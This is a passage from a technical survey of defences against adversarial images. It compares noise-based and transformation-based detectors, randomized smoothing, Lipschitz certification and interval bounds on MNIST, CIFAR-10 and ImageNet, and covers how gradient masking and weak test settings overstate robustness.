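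Ordinary networks tolerate much less noise on small images. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) found in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* that a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 could withstand noise of only σ = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet. With σ = 0.01 and 100 noisy copies, a check can reliably detect a flat boundary only if it lies within about 0.02 of the input.

The formula also works in reverse. If a share p of the noisy copies falls beyond a flat boundary, that boundary is −σΦ⁻¹(p) away. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared this estimate with the distance at which PGD found an error for two images. The estimate was 0.081 for the first image, where PGD found an error at 0.159, and 0.246 for the second, where PGD found one at 0.189. The boundaries looked roughly flat in the plotted slices, but the first estimate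 was about half the PGD distance and the second was about 30% above it. Randomized smoothing uses the same relation between the share of noisy copies and distance to prove a radius instead of estimating one.

### Voting over random points

In region-based classification, Cao and Gong take a majority vote over 1,000 random points from a cube around the image, in which each pixel value may move by up to r. To set r, they start at zero and increase it in steps of 0.01 for as long as the vote is at least as accurate as the base model on 5,000 clean validation images. This gave an r of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% and 90.1%, respectively.

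The method always returns a class, so it has no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Cao and Gong reported how often attacks succeeded. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. This attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. It always succeeded against the base models, but its ℓ2 version succeeded against the vote only 0.2% of the time on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

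Cao and Gong attribute this to adversarial examples being close to the boundary, but closeness alone cannot explain it. If the boundary is flat and the random points are spread evenly around the image, at least half of them fall on the same side as the image, however close the boundary is, so the vote would return the wrong class. For the true class to win, the wrong class must occupy a region narrow enough that most of the random points fall outside it.

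Attacks that go further into the wrong region succeed against the vote much more often. When any wrong class counted as a success, the ℓ2 attack beat the vote on 16% of CIFAR-10 images, an iterative attack with coarser steps on 85%, and a single-step attack on all of them. None of these attacks took the vote into account. Carlini and Wagner's attack also has a setting for how confident the wrong answer must be. With that setting raised, the attack succeeded every time on both datasets, using about twice the original perturbation on CIFAR-10 and about 1.7 times the original on MNIST.

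### Transforming the image

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares the prediction on the received image with predictions on simplified versions of it. One simplification reduces the number of possible colour values. Another smooths the image, for example by replacing each pixel value with the median of a small window around it. Simplifying the image should remove a carefully tuned perturbation but leave enough of the picture to recognise.

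Let h(x) be the list of class probabilities for image x and s₁, s₂ and so on the simplified versions. The statistic is the largest total change in the probabilities:

$$\text{score}(x)=\max_i\ \lVert h(x)-h(s_i(x))\rVert_1$$

It ranges from 0, when all the predictions are identical, to 2, when the model is certain of one class before a transformation and of another after it. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that at most 5% of clean training examples exceeded, and rejected images with higher scores. They first reported these rates on separate images, for attacks that ignored the defence:

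| Dataset | Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds show how much the transformations change the model's predictions on clean images. On MNIST, about 95% of clean digits keep almost exactly the same probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the defender has to let up to 57% of the probability move between classes, because a stricter threshold would reject too many clean images. Median smoothing with a 2-by-2 window, which accounted for most of the detections on CIFAR-10, lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

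Detection rates varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected at least 98% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attacks, but only 55% from a basic iterative attack and 21% from the single-step attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that the rates were lower for these two older attacks because they make larger perturbations, which squeezing removes less well. That explanation fits the single-step attack, but the iterative attack's perturbations were smaller on average than those of Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack.

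Some transformations have a radius because they limit how far each pixel value can move. Reducing colour depth to five bits leaves 32 possible values, so on a scale from 0 to 1, rounding moves a pixel value by at most 1/62, or about 4/255. With one bit, the limit is 0.5. A median filter has no such limit, because it can replace a black pixel with a white one. Both transformations test only one point and don't search for the direction in which the prediction is weakest, so the five-bit check can miss a decision boundary much closer than 4/255.

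Xu and colleagues tried an adaptive attack only on MNIST. It succeeded on 68% of images when it could change pixels without limit, but on only 1% when they clipped each change to 0.3. They applied this limit after the attack had finished, so they did not test an attacker who searches within the limit from the start.

### Measuring the direction in which the scores move

Noise can help reveal an adversarial example even when the predicted class stays the same. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) found that noise tends to push an adversarial example's class scores back towards the true class, usually without making it the predicted class. On a clean image, noise tends not to push the scores in any particular direction.

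Let y be the predicted class, z another class, f the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and η the noise. The change in z's score relative to y's is

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta)=\big[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big]$$

Some pairs of classes are naturally easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues measure the mean and standard deviation of this change on clean images for each pair. To test an image, they average the change over many noisy copies of it, subtract the clean mean and divide by the clean standard deviation. They reject the image if the result for any pair exceeds that pair's threshold, which is set to keep false alarms to about 1%.

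In an example with invented numbers, a network scores an altered image of a panda 9 for "gibbon" and 6 for "panda". Adding noise reduces the gap from 3 to 2 on average, so the prediction is still "gibbon", and a check that compared only the predicted classes would accept the image. But noise narrows that gap by only 0.2 on average for genuine gibbons, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the altered image's change of 1 is four standard deviations above the average for genuine gibbons.

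Against PGD with a budget of 8/255, the test detected 99.1% of adversarial examples on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 0.2% of clean images. On two smaller networks, it detected 95.0% and 93.8%, with false alarms on 0.8% and 1.4% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6% of attacks with a budget of 2/255, with false alarms on at most 1.9% of clean images.

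Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged the attack over 100 noisy copies. Detection on the three CIFAR-10 networks fell to between 71% and 81%, and false alarms rose to between 2.8% and 4.5%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later exposed flaws in the test with an attack designed for it.

Measurements by Roth and colleagues also explain why noise and worst-case search can disagree. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 distance to the nearest boundary was 0.27 for clean images and 0.37 for adversarial examples. A check that rejected the images closest to a boundary would therefore have rejected clean images more readily than attacked ones. The noise test worked because of the shape of the wrong-class region, which they describe as a cone surrounded by the true class.

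### Stable under noise but close to a boundary

*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) found that clean images on an ordinary network are remarkably robust to Gaussian noise, even though a gradient search can change their class with a tiny perturbation. One explanation is concentration of measure, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews. In a high-dimensional space, if a class covers less than half of the space, a very small average change per pixel can move most of its points out of the class. The theorems behind this require assumptions about how the images are distributed, such as a limit on how densely they cluster.

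Yu and colleagues use this combination as the signature of a clean image. Their detector measures three quantities:

- Δ, the total change in the class probabilities after adding Gaussian noise
- K_t, the number of gradient steps needed to reach a chosen other class
- K_u, the number of gradient steps needed to reach any other class

Yu and colleagues' method rejects an image if any of its measurements exceeds the threshold set for it. When it counts steps, it rejects images that are too hard to move to another class, while CPR rejects images that are too easy to move. Each rule suits a different kind of base model, and Yu and colleagues' rule would probably reject many clean images on the adversarially trained networks that CPR needs.

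The two kinds of test put an attacker in a bind. Moving deep into the wrong class makes an adversarial example stable under noise, but also increases the number of steps needed to change its class. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that tries to satisfy all three tests at once, and ran it with different step sizes on ImageNet. Each detector in this table had a false-alarm rate of 20%:

| Attack's step size | Noise alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | All three tests |
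|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The percentages are detection rates. With larger steps, the attack evaded the noise test but became easier to detect by step count. A detector that rejected 20% of images at random would catch 20% of attacks, so the noise test did worse than chance in two of the three rows.

At its lowest, the combined detector caught 49% of adaptive attacks with a large budget of about 25/255 (roughly 0.1), while rejecting one clean image in five. Feature squeezing caught at most 0.3% of the adaptive attacks on the same dataset. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the combined detector caught only 26%. It did much better against attackers unaware of it, catching at least 97.6% of attacks with a budget of 0.03, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

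On CIFAR-10, the lowest detection rate was 37%, with 20% false alarms. Yu and colleagues say that this dataset violates both of their assumptions, because its clean images are less stable under noise and lie further from the boundary. They recommend the detector only where both assumptions hold. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) includes the combined detector among its targets, and notes that researchers had already broken Cao and Gong's earlier noise-only defence in 2018.

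### Cost, access and false alarms

Checks without a search don't always need less computation. Feature squeezing with three transformations needs four forward passes, and Kalita and Singh's six transformations would need seven, compared with CPR's 22 passes. But Cao and Gong's vote needs 1,000. A graphics processor can handle many noisy copies at once, however, whereas the steps of a gradient search must run one after another.

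Yu and colleagues timed the parts of their detector on clean ImageNet images. The noise test took 0.07 seconds, the search for a chosen class 0.4 seconds and the search for any other class 4.5 seconds. The last search was slow because they set a high limit on the number of steps to avoid false alarms. The difference between the noise test and a ten-step check such as CPR would be much smaller.

Random and transformed neighbours have a clearer advantage in that they require less access to the model. A vote needs only the predicted classes, feature squeezing needs the probabilities, and Roth and colleagues' test needs the scores from which the probabilities are computed. None of them needs gradients, whereas a gradient search normally needs access to the model's weights. A defender could therefore add a vote or feature squeezing to a model that someone else runs and that returns only its predictions.

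A worst-case search raises false alarms when margins are small, while a noise check raises them when the model handles noise badly. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the share of unchanged predictions fell as noise increased for every training method it compared. More noise therefore causes more false alarms, as a larger radius does, but with a noise check the defender can start from an ordinary network and keep its higher accuracy on clean images.

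Roth and colleagues' results show how much that advantage depends on the attacker. They trained a small additional classifier to recover the original class from the noise statistics. With it, their ordinary wide residual network correctly classified 96.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 92.7% of attacked ones, compared with 87.3% and 55.2% for an adversarially trained version. When the attacker knew about the noise, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 91.7% on clean images and 56.0% on attacked ones. This reduced its lead under attack from 37.5 points to 0.8.

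## Can stability within the radius be proved?

CPR's search can miss a neighbour with a different class. Other methods can prove that the prediction is the same everywhere within some distance of an input. A consistency check can then accept only the inputs for which that distance is at least ρ.

Exact methods determine whether a disagreeing neighbour exists, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that nobody had yet run them on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Larger networks need conservative methods, which either prove stability or reach no conclusion.

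### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the base model's prediction with a vote. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If the vote is too close, the system abstains.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote has the same winner at every point within an ℓ2 distance of

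$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This holds because there is a limit to how many votes class A can lose when the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts a distance d in some direction. The shift changes each point's likelihood by a factor that depends only on how far along that direction the point lies. Class A therefore loses the most votes if the base model predicts A for everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In that worst case, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and the runner-up's rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The two are equal at d = R, so A wins at any shorter distance. In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers A's share from 90% to 61% at worst, and a shift of 0.64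 could lower it to 50%.

This relation also gave the estimate of the distance to a flat boundary, but for the vote it is a guarantee whatever the boundary's shape. Cohen and colleagues also proved that vote shares alone can never justify a larger radius. For a particular model, however, R can be far smaller than necessary. They constructed a model whose vote has the same winner everywhere, although the formula gives a radius close to zero at one input.

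The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the base model, whose prediction may change a tiny distance from the input. To get the guarantee, a defender has to return the winner of the vote.

### The number of copies limits the radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
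3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it in the formula, with p_B as the remainder. Otherwise abstain.

These are the radii that this method can prove with σ = 0.5:

| Copies | 90% of copies agree | All copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

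Even if all 100,000 sampled copies agree, about one in 14,500 of all possible copies could still have a different class. This limits the provable radius to 3.8σ. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 copies raises the limit by only a fifth.

On one graphics card, proving a radius took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Predicting an ImageNet image's class without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the leading class could have been ahead by chance. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

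An attacker can raise that rate by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied. Resubmitting an image may also help the attacker, unlike with CPR, because each attempt uses new noise and has up to a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee.

Two recent papers propose ways to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote counts in one forward pass, then lowers those predictions by a safety margin calculated from held-out examples, a method called conformal calibration. The margin is normally reliable only if new inputs resemble the held-out ones, and attacked inputs may not. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead calculates how the noise would spread through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, at nearly ten times the speed.

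### What σ gains and costs

More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to classify. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a proven radius at least that large. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, using the best of their noise levels for each radius:

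| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These figures are for classifiers that receive no credit for rejecting attacked images. By Tramèr's midpoint argument, the classifier in the first row becomes a detector for attacks of up to 1.0 if it rejects every image whose proven radius is below 0.5. Its accuracy with detection against those attacks would be 49%, ignoring the small sampling error, compared with 37% for the best classifier without the check. But it would answer only 49% of clean images correctly, instead of 67%.

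Randomized smoothing works with any architecture, but the base model must be trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* compares older smoothing methods under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 distance of 0.5, smoothing with uniform noise had a certified accuracy of 69.8% after noisy training and 10.2% after ordinary training. Guessing among the ten classes would be right about 10% of the time.

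### The Lipschitz check

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove stability from the class scores, without sampling. Let K_i be a number such that moving the input by a distance r changes the score for class i by at most K_i r. This is an upper bound on the score's Lipschitz constant. If the model predicts class j with score y_j, the check accepts the input only if

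$$y_j>\max_{i\ne j}\big\{y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\rho\big\}$$

The right-hand side covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls as fast as it can while a rival's rises as fast as it can. Suppose the top two scores are 6 and 4, and K is 3 for both. At a radius of 0.25, the gap of 2 could shrink by at most 1.5, so the check accepts the input. At a radius of 0.5, it could shrink by 3, so the check rejects it. The check is a threshold on the logit margin, like the substitute that Ngnawé and colleagues studied, but the Lipschitz bound proves that an accepted input's prediction cannot change within the radius.

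If the radius is ε/2, no two inputs within ε of each other can receive different classes, though the system may reject one or both. Leino and colleagues call this property global robustness. It holds for every such pair, including inputs far from any real image.

An upper bound on K is the product of the largest amounts by which the individual layers can stretch a vector. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network this product exceeds ten million, so no realistic gap between scores would be large enough to pass the check. Training the network with the check in place, and treating rejection as an extra class that is never the right answer, makes the loss penalise unnecessary steepness. After this training, the bound was 15.8, and the true value of K was at least 11.0.

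These are their results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The best earlier method in the comparison that gave certain rather than probable guarantees was BCP. The times are for proving stability on the whole test set:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0% | – |
| BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 5.8 seconds |
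| Lipschitz check | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 0.4 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1% | – | 64.2% | about 10 hours |

The network's true robust accuracy lies between 58.4% and 69.2%. A Lipschitz check with this radius rejects 18.6 of the 77.0 correct answers per 100 clean images. PGD found a nearby error for only 7.8 of those 18.6. The other 10.8 come from stable images that the check rejects unnecessarily or from unstable images where PGD missed the error.

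Leino and colleagues used one fixed global bound for the whole input space. Local bounds, computed separately around each input, can be tighter but take more time and memory. Leino and colleagues proved that if a two-class model can certify a set of points with local bounds, some model can certify the same points with a global bound. Like Yang and colleagues' proof about separated classes, this shows only that such a model exists, and training may not find it.

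### Larger networks and rounding errors

Multiplying the layers' bounds gives an exact bound for the network if every layer preserves distances. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build most of their network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. They also prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, the only distance-preserving convolution is one that shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign, so they replace convolutions with shifts. Their networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0.

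A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on a real computer, which rounds numbers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a Lipschitz checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness. But Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false guarantees from a formally verified checker. The checker computes in exact arithmetic, but the network it checks still rounds. Someone who controls the network's weights can cause such errors on ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's method adds a separate allowance for rounding error anywhere within the radius.

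### Interval bounds

Interval bounds suit the ℓ∞ norm because it limits the change to each pixel separately, so each pixel has its own range. If a pixel's value is 0.5 and the radius is 0.1, its range is 0.4 to 0.6. The checker computes the range of every unit in the first layer from the pixel ranges, then works through the remaining layers to the class scores. It accepts the input if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

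The ranges are often too wide, because the method doesn't track how values depend on each other. If two units copy the same pixel, and that pixel ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, their difference is always zero. Interval bounds treat the units as independent, so they give a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the network needs special training to keep them small. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that no layer-by-layer method of this kind had yet worked on a network large enough for ImageNet.

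### Certified detection for an existing network

*Lipschitz-margin* methods can also start from a network that someone has already trained. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, the defender estimates the Lipschitz constant near each input instead of proving a bound on it. The simpler of its two detectors runs PGD within the whole attack budget ε. Let q be the predicted class's lead over its closest rival at the received image, and q′ its lead at the end of the search, which is negative if the prediction has changed. The estimated slope is (q − q′)/ε, and the detector rejects the image if

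$$q+q'\le\frac{q-q'}{\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon$$

This simplifies to q′ ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an image exactly when the search removes the predicted class's lead, which makes it a consistency check with ρ = ε. The second detector also searches for a nearby point where the lead is largest. It rejects every image the first one does, and sometimes others.

A detector with that radius and a perfect search rejects every successful attack within the budget, because the clean image is a neighbour with a different class. On a VGG16-type network for CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected every attack tested. But at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the second detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images on an ordinary VGG16, and 32.2% after adversarial training.

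The paper reports formal guarantees for 62 to 82% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10. A guarantee applies when the estimated constant is large enough. The required size depends on the clean image, so a researcher can check this condition on a test set, but a defender who receives only the attacked image cannot. On SortNet, a network with a proven Lipschitz constant of 1, the guarantee covers every attack within the budget.

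### Certified detectors and certified classifiers

Tramèr's theorems predict that detection at one distance should be about as hard as classification at half that distance. Tramèr compared the best certified results he knew of for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm. The detector is by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), and the classifier, which is separate from TRADES, is by Zhang and colleagues (2020):

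| Detector's budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Classifier's budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The pairs differ by only one or two points. For certified methods, the theorems do not require such a close match, because a defender with unlimited computing time could certify any robust classifier by checking every input within the radius. Tramèr regards the agreement as further support for the factor of two, though the evidence comes from one detector and one classifier.

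At the same budget of 8/255, the detector reaches 37% and the classifier 33%, so the option to reject adds four percentage points. CPR's gain at that budget was larger, but a stronger attack could reduce it, whereas no attack within the budget can reduce the certified figures.

### Certified results since 2019

Recent work has mostly made certification faster or extended it to larger networks. The results below use different norms, distances and measures, so they do not form a ranking:

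| Work | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 1.0 | 37% certified accuracy |
| Leino and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.14 | 58.4% certified accuracy |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 1.0 | up to 8% above earlier Lipschitz networks |
| *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, 2026 | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | above ordinary smoothing, nearly ten times faster |
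| *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, 2026 | CIFAR-10, VGG16, ℓ2 | 62–82% of successful attacks rejected with a guarantee |

### The dimension barrier

Gaussian smoothing gives weak guarantees under the ℓ∞ norm. The vote shares guarantee stability only within an ℓ2 ball of radius R. An ℓ∞ budget is a cube, and in d dimensions its corners are √d times as far from the centre as its faces, so the largest cube that fits inside the ball has an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

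For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example guarantees stability only for changes of up to 2.9/255 per pixel value. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the limit is 8.8/255, reached only if every copy gets the same label. A standard ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels and √d is about 388, so the 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of only a third of 1/255 per pixel value.

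Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels in each direction, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

### Vanishing regions and misleading averages

Smoothing can also eliminate a class from part of the input space. Suppose a two-class model predicts B only in a narrow strip and A on both sides of it. If the strip is less than about 1.35σ wide, more than half of the noisy copies fall outside it even when the input is at its centre, so the vote never returns B. Cohen and colleagues used a strip like this to construct their example of an overcautious radius.

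In high dimensions, a bounded region must be much wider to keep its class after smoothing. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, nearly all noisy copies are about 14 away from the original, so a class predicted only within a ball of radius 13 would get almost no votes even at the ball's centre. Raising σ to get larger certified radii can therefore remove a class from places where the base model predicted it correctly.

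A common summary statistic, the average certified radius, can hide such failures. It is the mean proven radius over the test images, with wrong answers counted as zero. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) cites a paper whose title calls it "a poor metric for randomized smoothing". The formula for R shows one reason. A model that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right on one test image in ten. It gives all noisy copies of an image the same label, so with 100,000 copies each correct image gets a radius of 3.8σ. The average is 0.38σ, which the defender can make as large as they like by increasing σ, because the noise never changes the prediction.

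Even for a sensible model, the average radius can rise because of improvements on easy images. Raising p_A from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.76σ to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 50% to 78%. Certified accuracy at several radii shows whether the gain came from easy images or hard ones.

The cat example also shows that a prediction can be provably stable and still wrong. If an attacker has already moved the received image more than ρ past a boundary, the check can accept the wrong class with a valid certificate. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

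## When is a stable prediction still wrong?

A consistency check accepts a wrong answer if the base model predicts the same wrong class everywhere within ρ of the received image. It also accepts one if the model predicts a different class for some neighbour but the search fails to find that neighbour. The defender sees two matching predictions in both cases, so measuring how often either happens requires attacking the whole system. Even a perfect search leaves some errors, because the model can predict the same class everywhere within ρ of an image whose true class has changed.

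### Attacks larger than the model was trained for

The further an attacker can push an image into a wrong region, the more likely it is that all its neighbours share the wrong class. Chen and colleagues trained base models for one attack budget and then attacked them with a larger one, keeping the consistency radius the same. The table gives robust accuracy with detection for CPR and for a confidence threshold:

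| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget in training | 0.3 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Budget in the attack | 0.4 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Adversarial training with confidence | 0% | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 90.4% | 14.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES with confidence | 0% | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| TRADES with CPR | 86.7% | 18.7% | 21.9% |

On CIFAR-10, doubling the budget cut CPR's accuracy from 56.7% to 17.1% with adversarial training and from 57.1% to 21.9% with TRADES. The system with adversarial training classifies about 80 of every 100 clean images correctly. For about 63 of those 80, the attack found a version that the system accepted but misclassified.

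The check worked much better on MNIST, and Laidlaw and Feizi's bound may explain why. With a perfect search, an attacker can cause an accepted error only on images whose signed margin is below ε − ρ. This threshold is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 on MNIST, the same perturbation size the base model was trained for. On CIFAR-10 it is about 14.6/255, well above the 8/255 used in training.

The defender would need a radius of 8/255 to bring ε − ρ down to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Going by the measurements of Yang and colleagues, a check at that radius would reject nearly half of the base model's correct answers on clean images. The defender could instead train the base model for a larger perturbation budget, but the model then learns to ignore larger changes, including some that alter what the picture shows.

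### Searches that miss a neighbour

PGD follows the gradient, so it works only if small changes to the image produce small, informative changes in the model's output. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. Between two rounding points, a tiny shift changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and CPR's search ends where it started. The two predictions then always match, and the check accepts every image, even if the decision boundary is just past the next rounding point.

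This is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. It can also arise when a model is so confident that its loss is almost flat, or when gradients vanish or explode over a long chain of computations. It weakens both the defender's search in a consistency check and any gradient-based attack used to test the system. It doesn't affect an attacker who looks only at the predicted class.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an iterative computation on each input before classifying it. These defences adjust the image or the network and then return a class, whereas CPR may reject. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except in the first row, where the budget is 2/255:

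| What the defence does | Computing time | Reported | Re-tested | Base model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the network's internal activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Makes predictions on two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Cleans the image with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Applies a learned correction to the image | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
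| Raises confidence in the first prediction | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Moves the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Adjusts the image to look clean to a detector | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores structure shared by altered views of the image | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

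All nine were less robust than claimed. The last four made a robust base model slightly worse, and the others improved theirs only a little or needed a lot of computation to do so.

The confidence-raising defence is the clearest case of masking. It moves each image in a direction that raises the model's confidence in its first prediction, which almost never changes the prediction. The decision boundary therefore stays where it was, but the loss becomes so flat that attacks relying on the model's scores make little progress. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

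One defence searches for a nearby image on which the network gives similar predictions for two altered copies, then accepts the resulting prediction. On a base model with no robustness of its own, its accuracy under a strong attack was 3.7%, so agreement between the copies' predictions did not indicate a correct answer.

### How much of this applies to CPR?

The defence that raises the summed loss works most like CPR. It runs 20 PGD steps from the received image, within a radius of 8/255, and returns the class predicted at the end point. Its designers reported gains of two to four points. When Croce and colleagues tested it on three robust base models, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 61.0% on the first, stayed at 59.2% on the second, and rose from 45.0% to 45.2% on the third.

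CPR can't weaken its base model in the same way if rejecting an attacked image is allowed. Suppose the base model correctly classifies every version of an image within ε, and ρ is no larger than ε. Every neighbour within ρ of the clean image then gets the right class, so CPR accepts the clean image. For an altered version within ε, CPR can only return the right class or reject, however badly the search works. On CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, a stronger attack on the check could therefore remove CPR's 9.1-point gain, but it could not push the system below the base model's true robust accuracy, which is at most 47.6% according to tests.

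The designers of the activation-correcting method had argued that nobody could attack it properly, because an attacker would have to steer all the corrections to zero and the gradients were too difficult to compute. Croce and colleagues reply that a wrong class can survive corrections that aren't zero, and that an approximate gradient is enough for an attack. The designers of the confidence-raising defence had themselves noted that images made to fool the base model would fool their system too.

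Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising. They recommend testing them with attacks that use only predicted labels and with images that fool the base model, and always comparing the defence with the base model alone. If an attack designed for the defence does worse than a general one, the designed attack is probably faulty. A single-step attack that outperforms a many-step one is a similar warning sign. This often happened in the evaluation that produced the 51.0% in the table.

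If a defender can't get a certificate, they can at least test whether the search finds the boundary by running it on images whose distance to the boundary is already known from a slower attack.

### Tests that are too weak

An evaluation can also overstate robustness because of an attack tool's default settings. AutoAttack, the standard attack suite, returns the original image by default when it can't find an error. This makes no difference when it attacks a model directly. But several groups had used it to make images that fool a robust base model and then tested their full defence on the output, so most of their "attacked" images were clean. For the differential-equation defence, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with the default output and 52.2% with images altered as intended.

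A defence can also look better than it is when the base model is weak. The detector-guided method seemed to raise accuracy on SVHN from 10.5% to 62.0% when the attack ignored the defence, and accuracy was still 29.1% when the attack took it into account. However, ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40% on the same images at the same budget.

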